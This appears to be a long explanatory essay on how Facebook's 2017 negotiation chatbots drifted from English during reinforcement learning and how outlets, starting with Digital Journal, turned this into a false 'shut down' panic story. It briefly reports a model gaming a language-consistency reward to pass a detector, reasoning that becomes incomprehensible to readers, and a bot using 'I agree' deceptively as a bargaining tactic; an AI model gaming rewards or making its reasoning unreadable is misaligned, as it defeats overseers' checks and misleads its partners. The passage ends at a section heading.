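# Digital Journal's 2017 "shut down" headline and the Facebook negotiation bots

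## What Facebook's researchers did and why the bots stopped using normal English

Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* is a short news story from July 2017 about two chatbots at Facebook. Its headline suggests that the chatbots did something alarming and that someone shut them down. To judge whether the headline is accurate, readers need to know what the chatbots were for and why their messages stopped looking like English.

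Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the AI laboratory of the company now called Meta, built the chatbots. In June 2017 Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats, Yann Dauphin, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on training software to negotiate in written English. They picked negotiation because it takes both language and planning, and because every deal has a score, which makes success easy to measure.

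### The task and the data

Each negotiation starts with a pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Two negotiators see the same pile and have to split it by sending each other text messages. Each also sees a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball is worth to them. The researchers generated these values at random, but made the whole pile worth exactly 10 points to each side, every type of item worth something to at least one side, and some items worth something to both. These rules make it impossible for both sides to get 10.

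When one side signals that the talking is over, each side separately records who gets what. If the records match, each side scores the value of the items it got. Both score zero if the records conflict or if the negotiators give up, which they may do after ten turns.

To collect examples of people negotiating, the researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They gathered 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios (each a pile with one pair of value lists) and held back 252 scenarios for testing. The average dialogue had 6.6 turns of fewer than eight words each. About 80% ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

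### Imitation first, then reward

The researchers began with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, in this case conversations between people. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. It received the pile, one side's values and the conversation so far, and had to predict the next word and, at the end, the division that the two people had agreed on. The researchers used each dialogue twice, once from each side's point of view. Nobody labelled the messages as offers, refusals or concessions.

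Training by imitation produced bots that wrote fluently but bargained badly. It did not reward them for getting a deal worth 9 points rather than 5. Lewis and colleagues found the bots too willing to compromise, and suggested this might be because there are few ways to word an acceptance and many ways to word a counter-offer. An acceptance is therefore often the most likely next message, even when holding out would earn more points.

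The researchers added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them. The reward was the value of the items the bot obtained. In 4,086 simulated conversations, the bot practised against another bot instead of a person, a method called self-play.

In one successful test dialogue from the paper, a bot and a person divide one book, one hat and three balls. To the bot, the book is worth 6 points, the hat 4 and each ball nothing. To the person, the book is worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The bot offers the balls in exchange for the rest, the person asks for the book, the bot repeats its demand in slightly different words, and the person gives in. The bot gets 10 points for the book and hat, and the person gets 6 for the balls.

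Suppose the bot reaches that same deal during self-play. Training then goes back over every word the bot wrote and gives each one a weight:

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the bot's score, μ is the running average of its scores, T is the length of the dialogue, t is the position of the word, and γ is a discount factor, which the researchers set at 0.95. The score r is 10. If μ is 6 (an assumed figure, for illustration), the last word gets a weight of 4, and a word ten places earlier gets 0.95 to the tenth power times 4, or about 2.4. Training then adjusts the network to make each of those words more likely in a similar context, with bigger adjustments for bigger weights. If the bots had failed to reach a deal, r would have been 0, the last word would have had a weight of −6, and training would have made everything the bot had written less likely.

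This method is crude because it credits or blames all the words, the later ones more, without identifying which of them won the deal.

### What the reward left out

The formula contains only a score, an average score and a position, so nothing in it measures English. If the bot wins the book and the hat with a string of gibberish, the gibberish gets the same weights as a polite, grammatical offer of the same length would. Any English the bot still uses after the second stage is left over from the first, and each update can remove a little of it. Batra later gave the same explanation to the magazine Fast Company, in a remark that The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* repeated: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

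The bot still can't write just anything, because its messages have to steer the other side towards a matching record of the deal, or both score zero. It therefore has to use wording that its partner responds to. This limits the bot less if the partner is also learning, because the two can change together. One bot's odd phrase starts to work, the other adjusts to it, and neither has any reason to go back. This fits what the FAIR researchers saw, as the text moved away from human language when they updated both bots during self-play.

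Researchers now use the term language drift for this gradual departure from normal wording when training rewards only results. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied a related case, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a simple check of the final answer sets the reward. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average distance between the probability of each possible text in human usage and its probability under the model. They proved that this distance has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer, even if the expected reward never falls during training. Supervised training does limit the distance, because the examples are a fixed distance from human language and training moves the model towards them.

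The proof is about what training allows and doesn't predict that any particular run will drift. It also concerns reasoning models, which, unlike the bots, have no bargaining partner to stay coordinated with. But its main argument also applies to the bots. If training rewards only the deal, the wording of the negotiation can change without lowering the reward.

### Bob and Alice

The FAIR paper contains no sample of the drifted text. The Atlantic published the famous one on 20 June 2017, in an article by Adrienne LaFrance that Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reproduces in full. In it, two bots named Bob and Alice are bargaining. Bob opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" eight times in all. The next ten messages change very little. Alice changes "zero" to "a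 ball" and back, while Bob adds and drops a few copies of "i" and once sends only an "i" and a row of full stops.

One popular reading of the repeated words in Bob and Alice's exchange is that the bots were counting. Digital Journal reported that the researchers took the repetition to show the bots working out how many of each item to take. This reading draws on a comment by Batra, who said that a bot might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of something. Batra was illustrating how a code could work in principle, not translating the exchange. A literal count also doesn't fit very well, because Alice says "to me" eight times and a pile in the published task never held more than seven objects.

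The other possibility is that the repetition is mostly a malfunction. Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist whom LaFrance interviewed, published his answers the same day in a Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). The exchange strongly reminded him of the output Google Translate then gave when people fed it nonsense. He said it was "probably not" something like a new human language, but added that there was too little information to tell. A later paper on bargaining software, *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), cites the FAIR work as a case where reinforcement learning led to "degenerate solutions", with ungrammatical messages.

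The only evidence that the odd text carried meaning is that a spokesperson for the laboratory told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful deals. But the text may not have carried the terms of those deals, since two bots that had trained together might also have settled on a default split that needed few words. The Atlantic's article doesn't give the pile, the values or the final division for the printed exchange, so readers cannot test any translation. All readings of the repeated words are conjecture, but they still appear as fact. *Building a Unified AI-Centric Language System* (Wang and Wen, 2025), for instance, presents the bots as a well-known example of machines that invented an efficient shorthand.

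### Two changes to the training

The researchers dealt with the drift by changing the training recipe, and the paper describes both changes in passing.

The researchers stopped updating the partner, so in the runs behind the published results only one bot learned from self-play. Its partner was the imitation-trained model from the first stage, with its parameters frozen. That model kept responding to messages as it had after training on thousands of human dialogues, and it could not learn a private code. Gibberish could then earn points only if it happened to get a good deal from this particular model, which is possible but presumably much harder than making an offer in English.

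The researchers also kept training the learning bot to imitate people, giving it one supervised update on a batch of the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. In effect, this update penalizes departures from human English, because it corrects the bot whenever it gives a low probability to the words that people wrote.

FAIR's announcement, *Deal or no deal?*, covers both measures in plainer terms. In it, Facebook itself wrote that when both bots kept learning, they "developed their own language for negotiating". The reference list in Harvard's *Facebook's Negotiating Chatbots* dates the announcement to 14 June 2017 and the paper to 16 June. Anyone could therefore read about the drift and the researchers' steps to prevent it weeks before the shutdown claim appeared.

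Later work addressed the cause more directly. In the FAIR design, the same parameters governed both what to say and how to say it, so training the model to bargain could damage its grammar. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, a follow-up from December 2017, had the model choose a plan first and then put it into words, and let reinforcement learning change only the part that chose the plan. The 2018 paper on decoupling similarly applied reinforcement learning to coarse moves, such as an intention to propose a price, while a separate component wrote the sentences. Its tests showed that this avoided the degenerate text.

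### How well the bots bargained

The published bots also planned ahead with a method the paper calls dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, a bot drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result.

The researchers tested four versions against the imitation-only bot and against people on Mechanical Turk. Scores are out of 10, with the tested bot's score listed first, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

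| Version of the bot | Score against the imitation-only bot | Score against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The bot that used both methods easily beat the imitation-only bot. It was also the only one of the four bots to outscore its human partners, averaging 4.6 to their 4.2. But the imitation-only bot averaged 4.7 against people, so the combined bot's lead came from its partners scoring less, which happened because so many of the talks failed. When the two sides reached a deal, the combined bot averaged 8.0 and the person 7.1.

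Talks with the reward-trained bots failed because the bots tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Freezing the simulated partner during training helped keep the bots' English intact, but it also meant that they practiced only against a partner that gave in easily, where repeating a demand works well. Facebook wrote that its best bot matched human negotiators. That is fair as far as scores go, but the announcement gave no figure for the talks that collapsed.

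The finished bots wrote English, and few of the people in the test appeared to realise that they were dealing with a machine. Reinforcement learning did make the bot slightly worse at predicting what people write. Its perplexity, a measure on which lower means more human-like, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language. They also noticed that the version with both methods would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, a message that starts this way usually comes at the end, with little further haggling, so the words had become useful as a tactic.

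### Language drift in recent systems

Drift now appears mainly in the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that its model R1-Zero, whose training rewarded only correct answers in the right format, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. For the successor model, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, consistency declined without this reward and held steady with it, but the reward slightly worsened coding results. *Magistral* (2025) reports that a similar reward, combined with some translated training problems, kept language switching to a minimum without hurting performance. Researchers still disagree about whether mixing languages helps a model reason. Li, Xin and colleagues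 (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that forcing a model to stay in Chinese cut its accuracy on one mathematics test by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on another, while *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found no significant effect from denser mixing. Like the 2017 reward, a consistency reward can also encourage something other than what its designers wanted. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that apparently learned to insert just enough of the required language to pass an automatic detector. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems and found that, in two of them, reinforcement learning left the reasoning harder for other models to follow than imitation did. The third could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no extra drift,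 which supports their view that drift comes with learning something new. Drift also occurs in large models. NashTech, a software company, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos 5, which late in training began a card puzzle in readable language that "gradually becomes incomprehensible".

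## What Digital Journal published and where its claim came from

Digital Journal took its account of the experiment from Mark Wilson's 14 July 2017 article about the bots in Co.Design, the design section of Fast Company. It names no other source for events at Facebook. Wilson had interviewed the researchers and explained what they stopped and why, but Digital Journal omitted most of that explanation.

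### The Co.Design article

Wilson's headline was a question about AI in general. The MetaFilter thread *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017), posted the next day, takes its title from that headline and reproduces the subheading. According to the subheading, Facebook's researchers realised that their bots were "chattering in a new language", and "Then they stopped it." "It" could refer to the chattering or the language, but a hurried reader could also take it to mean the whole system. That ambiguity probably caused much of the misunderstanding.

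The article itself is clearer. Wilson wrote that Facebook chose to require plain English from its negotiation bots. Batra explained that the bots had strayed from it because nothing in the training rewarded English, and Lewis said the team wanted bots that could talk to people. Requiring English makes sense only for bots that are still running. The team's motive was also common in the industry. According to Slashdot's summary of Wilson's reporting, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017), Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple were also more interested in AI that talks to humans.

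The fact-checking site Snopes was a little generous when it later praised Wilson's article as having "nary a hint of dystopian fear-mongering". Wilson asked whether people should let machines "gossip out of our earshot", and warned that humans would then have no idea what the machines were telling each other. But Wilson's answer was "Maybe", because a shared machine language might let phones, refrigerators and cars work together more easily. The worry was about products that companies might build one day, and Wilson did not give it as Facebook's reason for changing the bots.

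The article contains a technical error that helps trace later articles that drew on it. Wilson wrote that researchers call this kind of contest between bots a "generative adversarial network". That term refers to a different design, in which one network produces fake samples, such as images, and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Each FAIR bot was trained to raise its own score in a game where both sides could do well, not to fool or detect the other.

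### Digital Journal's headline and body

Digital Journal reported a shutdown as fact in its headline, *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*. The article's web address contains a different phrase, "a step closer to Skynet", which refers to the fictional AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The body of the article, as it now stands on Digital Journal's website, never describes a shutdown. It reports that Facebook's researchers noticed the AI "had given up on English", then moves on to Bob and Alice without saying what the researchers did next. It omits both Lewis's explanation and Wilson's statement that Facebook decided to require English.

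The other two examples in the body also fit the headline poorly, because neither involves anyone switching anything off. Digital Journal describes the Facebook case as the latest in a "long line" of similar ones, including these two. At OpenAI, an experiment "succeeded in letting AI bots learn their own languages", so the private language was the goal. At Google, researchers found that a neural network for translation had developed its own internal language, and Google had already added that network to its public Translate service.

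The body of the article takes no position on whether languages like the bots' are dangerous. Digital Journal wrote that there was "not yet enough evidence to determine whether they present a threat" that would let machines overrule their operators. This leaves an alarming possibility open, but it does not report that Facebook's researchers were afraid. The article makes a milder complaint that such languages make AI harder to develop because people cannot follow them.

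If anything, the body of the article is too admiring. Digital Journal called the bots' phrases "more logical" than their English equivalents and described invented languages as the most efficient solution to major problems. Nobody had shown that either claim was true of Bob and Alice, whose exchange may have been mostly a malfunction.

Someone at Digital Journal thought of Skynet, which appears in the article's web address but not in its headline. An editor may have replaced a Skynet headline with a calmer one, but two titles for one story seem to have been normal at Digital Journal. Its Facebook article links to a story called "DeepMind's new AI can use imagination to contemplate the future", apparently the one whose headline on the site is *DeepMind creates ‘imaginative’ AI that can create and plan*. That story's web address also differs from its headline.

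### Two versions of the summary line

Digital Journal's article originally had a summary line, the short text between the headline and the body. A blog post from July 2017, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language*, preserves it along with most of the article. In the line's three sentences, Digital Journal claimed that an AI system at Facebook had created its own language, that it had developed code words to communicate more efficiently, and that researchers switched it off once they "realized the AI was no longer using English". Digital Journal did not spell out the headline's claim anywhere else.

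The same three sentences appear in an undated forum post, where a user pasted the start of the Digital Journal article under the comment "Soon they'll be taking over". The excerpt stops after the first paragraph of the body, so it includes the shutdown but none of the hedging later in the article.

The summary line no longer appears on Digital Journal's site, but its removal was almost certainly not a quiet retraction. The site seems to have dropped all its summary lines, perhaps in a redesign, and it has kept the "shut down" headline. Another Digital Journal story from that month, Walker (2017), *DeepMind founder thinks AI will need to build on neuroscience*, originally opened with a paragraph about a "leading artificial intelligence expert", but the current version begins with the paragraph after it. The story about DeepMind's imaginative AI has lost its opening in the same way.

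EEJournal (2017), an electronics trade publication, posted a short notice on 28 July with a more alarming version of the line. The notice's first two sentences match Digital Journal's word for word. According to the third, the researchers shut the system down because it "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". The notice then refers readers to Digital Journal for the rest.

The blog copy ends with the researchers acting because the bots have stopped using English, which exaggerates something that did happen. EEJournal's notice ends with them acting out of fear, a motive found in neither the FAIR paper nor Wilson's article.

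EEJournal's staff may have written the new ending themselves, or Digital Journal may have run two versions of the line. The Skynet phrase in the web address makes that second possibility easier to believe. Still, two separate copies have the ending about English and only EEJournal has the one about losing control, so the evidence favours the milder wording as Digital Journal's own. The evidence is too weak to attribute the story of frightened researchers to Digital Journal.

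The summary line and the body may have had different writers, since the summary uses the American spelling "realized" and the body uses the British "realised". This is weak evidence, but if an editor added the headline and summary to a finished article, that could easily explain why they report a shutdown and the body does not.

### From stopping a behaviour to switching off a system

The claim changed in two steps between the laboratory and Digital Journal's headline.

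| Source | What the researchers stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR paper, June 2017 | Updating both bots during self-play | The bots' wording moved away from human language |
| Co.Design, 14 July 2017 | The bots' use of their own language | Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people |
| Digital Journal, headline and summary line, by 28 July 2017 | The AI system | It had invented a language and no longer used English |
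| Digital Journal, body | Nothing | None |

Early coverage stayed close to the paper. In June the Poetry Foundation (2017) repeated The Atlantic's report that the researchers "had to tweak one of their models" and use a fixed one instead. Wilson's "stopped it" is vaguer but still accurate if "it" means the language. Digital Journal's "shut down" implies that the researchers turned off a machine or system, not that they stopped a way of talking.

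FAIR changed the bots' training instead of shutting the system down, and the working bots that resulted went on to bargain with people. Digital Journal also got the order of events wrong. It wrote that the researchers had "recently noticed" the change in the bots' language and, in the summary line, that they shut the system down when they realised what was happening. This suggests an emergency in July, but FAIR had published its remedy in June.

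The headline could be accurate if "AI" means one pair of half-trained models. Researchers end training runs all the time, and the runs that produced the drifted text ended too, presumably because someone at FAIR stopped them. But nothing in the headline suggests anything so routine.

Some readers still worked out why the experiment had stopped. On MetaFilter, a user called Pyry guessed within a day of Wilson's article that the researchers had stopped because the experiment "had settled into an uninteresting problem state", not for fear of creating Skynet. Two weeks later, a user called Steel reached much the same view in *Researchers shut down an AI that developed its own language* (2017), a thread on the forum for the video game Kerbal Space Program. Steel accepted that there had been a shutdown but supposed the researchers simply wanted the end result in English, and called the story "a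 little sensationalised".

### Who said "shut down" first

Digital Journal published its article no earlier than 14 July, because it cites a Co.Design article from that day, and EEJournal's notice shows it was online by 28 July. The page on Digital Journal's site now has no date or byline.

Digital Journal's article numbers suggest a date near the middle of that range. The Facebook story is number 498142, and James Walker published number 498145, a story about DeepMind and neuroscience, on 21 July. If the numbers follow the order of publication, the Facebook story appeared on or shortly before that day. But the site might have assigned a number when a writer opened a draft, which could be days before publication. The links between articles don't help date the story. The Facebook story and Walker's (2017) *DeepMind creates 'imaginative' AI that can create and plan*, published on 27 July, link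 to each other, so at least one of the links could be a later addition.

Walker is also an obvious candidate for author of the Facebook story, having covered AI for Digital Journal in the same fortnight. That is only a guess, because the blog that copied all three stories kept Walker's byline on the two about DeepMind but shows no byline on this one.

At least three other outlets described a shutdown at around the same time, and all of them credited Co.Design:

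- The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* has the joke that Facebook "shut the robot revolution down before it could begin". The page has no date, so it could be older than Digital Journal's article. It repeats Wilson's mistake about generative adversarial networks.
- IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017), dated 28 July, has the AI proving so good at its job that "the plug was pulled". It does report that Facebook wanted the bots to speak English so that people could understand them.
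- Macy (2017), in *Researchers Pull Plug on AI After It Invents Own Language*, wrote for the games site IGN that researchers had "pulled the plug". A blog copied the story on 28 July, so IGN had published it by then.

Macy's story contradicts itself, because programmers rework the code "to get the AI back on track" after the plug has been pulled. Reworking the code is roughly what FAIR did, and Digital Journal left it out. Neither Macy nor IFLScience mentions Digital Journal. They may have read it without giving credit, or they may have turned Wilson's "stopped it" into a pulled plug on their own, which would have been a small change.

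The posts that introduced Wilson's article on MetaFilter on 15 July and on Slashdot on 16 July both kept the original "stopped it". By 28 July, several sites were using "shut down" and "pulled the plug". Digital Journal was among the first outlets to report a shutdown, in the limited sense that its article was online by the day the earliest datable versions appeared. If the clue in the article number is right, it was about a week ahead of them, but The Mary Sue could still have been earlier. Digital Journal's influence is easier to establish. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* names it as the source for the shutdown, and TechSpot's *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language* repeats its small misquotation of Batra, "drift off from understandable language", which adds a "from" that was not in Co.Design's version.

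## How other outlets repeated and enlarged the claim

Several outlets credited Digital Journal when they repeated the shutdown claim, but the biggest wave of coverage came at the end of July, mostly from outlets that credited another source or none. Their stories closely resemble Digital Journal's, but this is weak evidence of copying because all the outlets could have drawn on Mark Wilson's Co.Design article.

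### Outlets that named Digital Journal

PC Gamer took the shutdown claim from Digital Journal and copied a sentence about code words almost word for word from its summary line. It also attributed emotions to both sides, writing that the AI "had grown fed up" with the inconsistencies of English and that the researchers were "spooked" because the bots could talk without anyone else knowing what they were sharing. The line under the headline was "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins." The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) included both the headline and that line among the viral examples it collected on 2 August.

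PC Gamer's writer had evidently read Co.Design too, because the article quotes a remark by Batra that Digital Journal left out. The article gives Facebook's real reason for the change near the end, but its first few paragraphs tell only the story of frightened researchers.

NTD, a New York-based television network, stayed closer to Digital Journal. A blog preserves its story under the title *Facebook Shut Down AI After It Invented Its Own Language*. NTD wrote that researchers "took it offline when they realized it was no longer using English", a light rewording of the milder summary line. It kept the OpenAI and Google examples, the misquotation of Batra and the caution that there was not enough evidence of a threat. It added a photograph of "Han the Robot", a Hanson Robotics machine unrelated to Facebook, and a passage on a dispute about AI between Tesla head Elon Musk and Facebook head Mark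 Zuckerberg.

NTD also reported that the Facebook team believed Bob might have been saying something like "I'll have three and you have everything else." Digital Journal had offered that sentence only as an example of a comparable English phrase. NTD then quoted FAIR's June announcement on how the reward worked. In the same announcement, FAIR explained how the researchers kept the bots' English intact, so NTD had the correct account but still reported that they took the system offline.

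Financial Advisor, an American magazine for investment professionals, carried much the same text, taken from The Epoch Times, a newspaper affiliated with NTD. Bill Taylor, a chief executive, quoted a long extract and wrote above it: "This is either terrifying or a huge breakthrough. Uh, I choose terrifying." He added that Musk might be right and that robots "are NOT our friends". By then the story had gone from Co.Design to Digital Journal to The Epoch Times to Taylor, without a new interview with anyone at Facebook.

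The Brazilian technology site Showmetech went further. In its article *Artificial Intelligence of the Facebook creates your own secret language*, Hermsdorf credited Digital Journal with the news that researchers "were forced to shut down" the system, and wrote that they made the decision "immediately" because they worried about losing control of it.

Hermsdorf probably did not invent that motive, because it also appears in EEJournal's notice of 28 July. Hermsdorf could have read the notice, but two outlets credit Digital Journal and give the same motive, which makes it more likely that Digital Journal ran a second, more frightening version of its summary line. PC Gamer's "spooked" might also come from that version.

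Hermsdorf seems to have combined several articles. The remark about insufficient evidence of a threat appears twice, once close to Digital Journal's wording and once close to NTD's. The opening sentence, which includes the word "forced", nearly matches the opening of a story in The Santiago Times, an English-language news site in Chile. That story doesn't mention Digital Journal. Of the alarming details, "immediately" is therefore the most likely to be Hermsdorf's own.

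### From the Inquisitr to the Indian press

In *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Sneha (2017) found that most Indian outlets had taken the story from the news agency IANS. IANS cited a 30 July report in Tech Times, an American technology site, and Tech Times linked to a story published the day before by the Inquisitr, another American site. Sneha wrote that the Inquisitr and several other sites had taken the bots' strange dialogue from Co.Design and built a Skynet story around it.

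Tech Times did the same. The web address of its article, preserved in a gaming forum post titled *AI Shut Down After it Invents its Own Language*, includes the words "system shut down before it evolves into skynet". Much of the article's text also appears to survive, because The Santiago Times printed, without credit, the sentences that IANS quoted from Tech Times. According to this text, Facebook had to pull the plug "because things got out of hand". The next sentence adds, half-jokingly, that the AI "did not start shutting down computers worldwide or something of the sort".

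The phrase about things getting out of hand appears in a story on the Indian technology site FactorDaily that seems to be the IANS text. Gadgets 360, the technology arm of the broadcaster NDTV, moved the phrase up to the first sentence of its story, *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*.

IANS also seems to have added the claim that the bots disobeyed their instructions. The text in The Santiago Times correctly says that nobody had confined the bots to English. The version on FactorDaily says the chatbots were "defying the codes provided", which implies that they broke a rule when no such rule existed. Gadgets 360 repeated the claim of defiance in the highlights at the top of its page.

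Every version kept one accurate detail, that the researchers forced the systems to speak to each other only in English. Each version says they did this after shutting the systems down. Facebook could hardly have done that with a system it had abandoned, but none of the writers dwelt on the point.

Sneha's reconstruction doesn't include Digital Journal, and the wording of the dialogue also suggests a different source. In the passage of Co.Design's article that Snopes reproduces, Bob's first line is "I can can I I everything else", with "can" twice. Digital Journal, PC Gamer and NTD printed only one "can". The Santiago Times has both, so its text probably comes from Co.Design's. The Inquisitr's writer could still have got the idea of a shutdown from Digital Journal, whose article was already online, but there is no evidence of that.

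The Daily Dot, an American online news site, also cited Tech Times. Tracy's article there, *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, described Facebook as being in a "Terminator-esque situation".

### The peak on 31 July and 1 August

Excitement among journalists "hit the roof" on Monday 31 July, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The American technology site BGR published one of the most quoted headlines, *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI*. Its article names no source but has the same doubled "can" as Co.Design's text.

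BGR reported that Facebook had "no choice but to shut down the system" because humans could not understand the bots while the bots "fully understood each other", though nobody had shown that they did. The article ends by referring to "the events of this weekend", as if the shutdown had happened a day or two earlier. Fox News republished it as *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (Wehner, 2017), although the body of the article describes no engineers panicking. The Fox page is dated 26 September, but the headline was already notorious by 31 July, when *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) quoted it on the technology site Gizmodo and compared the story's spread to a game of "content telephone".

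British newspapers repeated the claim over the same two days. On 31 July the robotics site Robohub posted the opening of the Independent's story, credited there to Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down*. It began, "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences". The Independent later softened that sentence but kept "robots" in its headline, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017). TruePublica's *Robots Inventing Own Language Is Fake News* (2017) quotes the Telegraph's headline as "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language".

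The FAIR bots were programs that exchanged text, but many of the pictures that ran with the story showed robots. TruePublica reproduced the Independent's illustration, a hairless humanoid face with lopsided ears. A BBC report excerpted in Broadband Breakfast's *Facebook’s Foray into Artificial Intelligence Stirs Worries of Robot Revolt* (2017) noted that the Sun had included "scary-looking androids". A reader who saw only the picture and the headline could reasonably have imagined two robots talking in a room.

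The Sun also quoted an expert who said the danger was real. Its article, *Facebook shuts off AI experiment* (Beal and Jehring, 2017), appeared just after midnight on 1 August under the label "ROBOSTOP". Kevin Warwick, a British robotics professor, told the newspaper that anyone who saw no danger had "their head in the sand". He argued that people did not know what the bots were saying, and that the result "could be lethal" if military robots made agreements with each other in the same way. A second expert, Kate Adamson, said it felt "a bit like The Terminator".

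Warwick's warning concerns machines that can act in the physical world. It might be fair for military robots, but the Facebook bots could only divide up imaginary books, hats and balls. Warwick also wrongly called the exchange the first recorded communication of its kind. In March, OpenAI researchers had published work on bots that develop their own language, as Sneha pointed out. Ryan Lowe, a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that this was a "very general phenomenon".

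Beal and Jehring reported Facebook's explanation that it had halted the experiment because the result was "not what they set out to investigate", and they ended the article with a comment that there was "nothing to worry about in the short term". But both come after the lethal robots and the comparison with *The Terminator*. They also wrote that researchers "pulled the plug when they realised what was happening", which is similar to the end of Digital Journal's milder summary line. The Sun didn't credit Digital Journal, and the similarity is too slight to show that its reporters had read it.

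Other outlets soon repeated Warwick's warning without the reassurance. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* credited the Sun and ended on the military robots, although it had earlier explained that Facebook wanted bots that could deal with humans. NTD based its first story on Digital Journal's account, then built a second around Warwick and Adamson, also crediting the Sun. The two stories document a link between Digital Journal's readers and the tabloid coverage, but they show that NTD borrowed from both, not that the Sun borrowed from Digital Journal. The Mirror also led with an expert's warning, under a headline that The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) quotes as "Robot intelligence is dangerous".

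Other outlets also dramatized the story. The Daily Mail, in a passage that TruePublica quotes, described bots that had been "left alone" to practise and a discovery "when the experimenters returned", which made it sound as if the bots had escaped control while the researchers were away. FAIR had planned the practice sessions as part of the bots' training. According to The Register, The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and the Australian broadcaster Seven News called the affair an "artificial intelligence emergency".

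A few writers repeated the shutdown claim without the fear. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) credited Co.Design with the news that Facebook had "pulled the plug", and treated the bots as a project that had not gone to plan. A writer could therefore believe in the shutdown without believing there had been a panic. Most of the fear came from what each outlet added to the claim.

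### Why the story spread in late July

FAIR announced its work on 14 June, and The Atlantic published Bob and Alice's exchange six days later. Neither caused alarm at the time. The alarmed coverage came later, plausibly because Musk and Zuckerberg had by then started arguing in public about whether AI was dangerous.

On 15 July, the day after Wilson's article appeared, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reported that he wanted the government to step in quickly. Answering viewers' questions in a livestream on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible", Rappler reported. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". *Elon Musk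 Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) treated the reply as the latest attack in a continuing fight.

A story in which Facebook lost control of its own AI seemed to prove Musk right and Zuckerberg wrong in their quarrel. NTD wrote that the incident put Musk's warnings in perspective. BGR suggested that Zuckerberg might now "change his tune a bit".

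Some outlets got the dates wrong, which made the incident fit better with the dispute between Musk and Zuckerberg. The text on FactorDaily said the incident "took place just days after a verbal spat" between the two men, but also that FAIR's researchers noticed the new language in June, which contradicts this. Gadgets 360 kept both statements. Tracy made a similar mistake in the Daily Dot, placing the shutdown a few days after Zuckerberg's remarks. FAIR had published both the drift and the remedy a month before Musk spoke to the governors.

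The quarrel's effect on the story's spread is a matter of judgement. Snopes wrote that it was "probably not a coincidence" that Musk's warning and the Facebook story were both among the top trending news of July. The Logical Indian argued that many misleading articles were attempts to exploit the quarrel for attention on social media. Neither gave figures on readers or shares. Many writers saw a connection, but they might have run the story anyway. It had a short, eerie dialogue and an obvious comparison with a famous film, and once several large sites had published it, others had a reason to follow.

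The quarrel is also a poor explanation for the shutdown claim itself. Digital Journal mentioned Musk only as the founder of OpenAI and did not mention Zuckerberg. If its article numbers reliably indicate the date, it had published its headline by about 21 July, two days before Zuckerberg's livestream.

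## What the researchers said and how far the corrections reached

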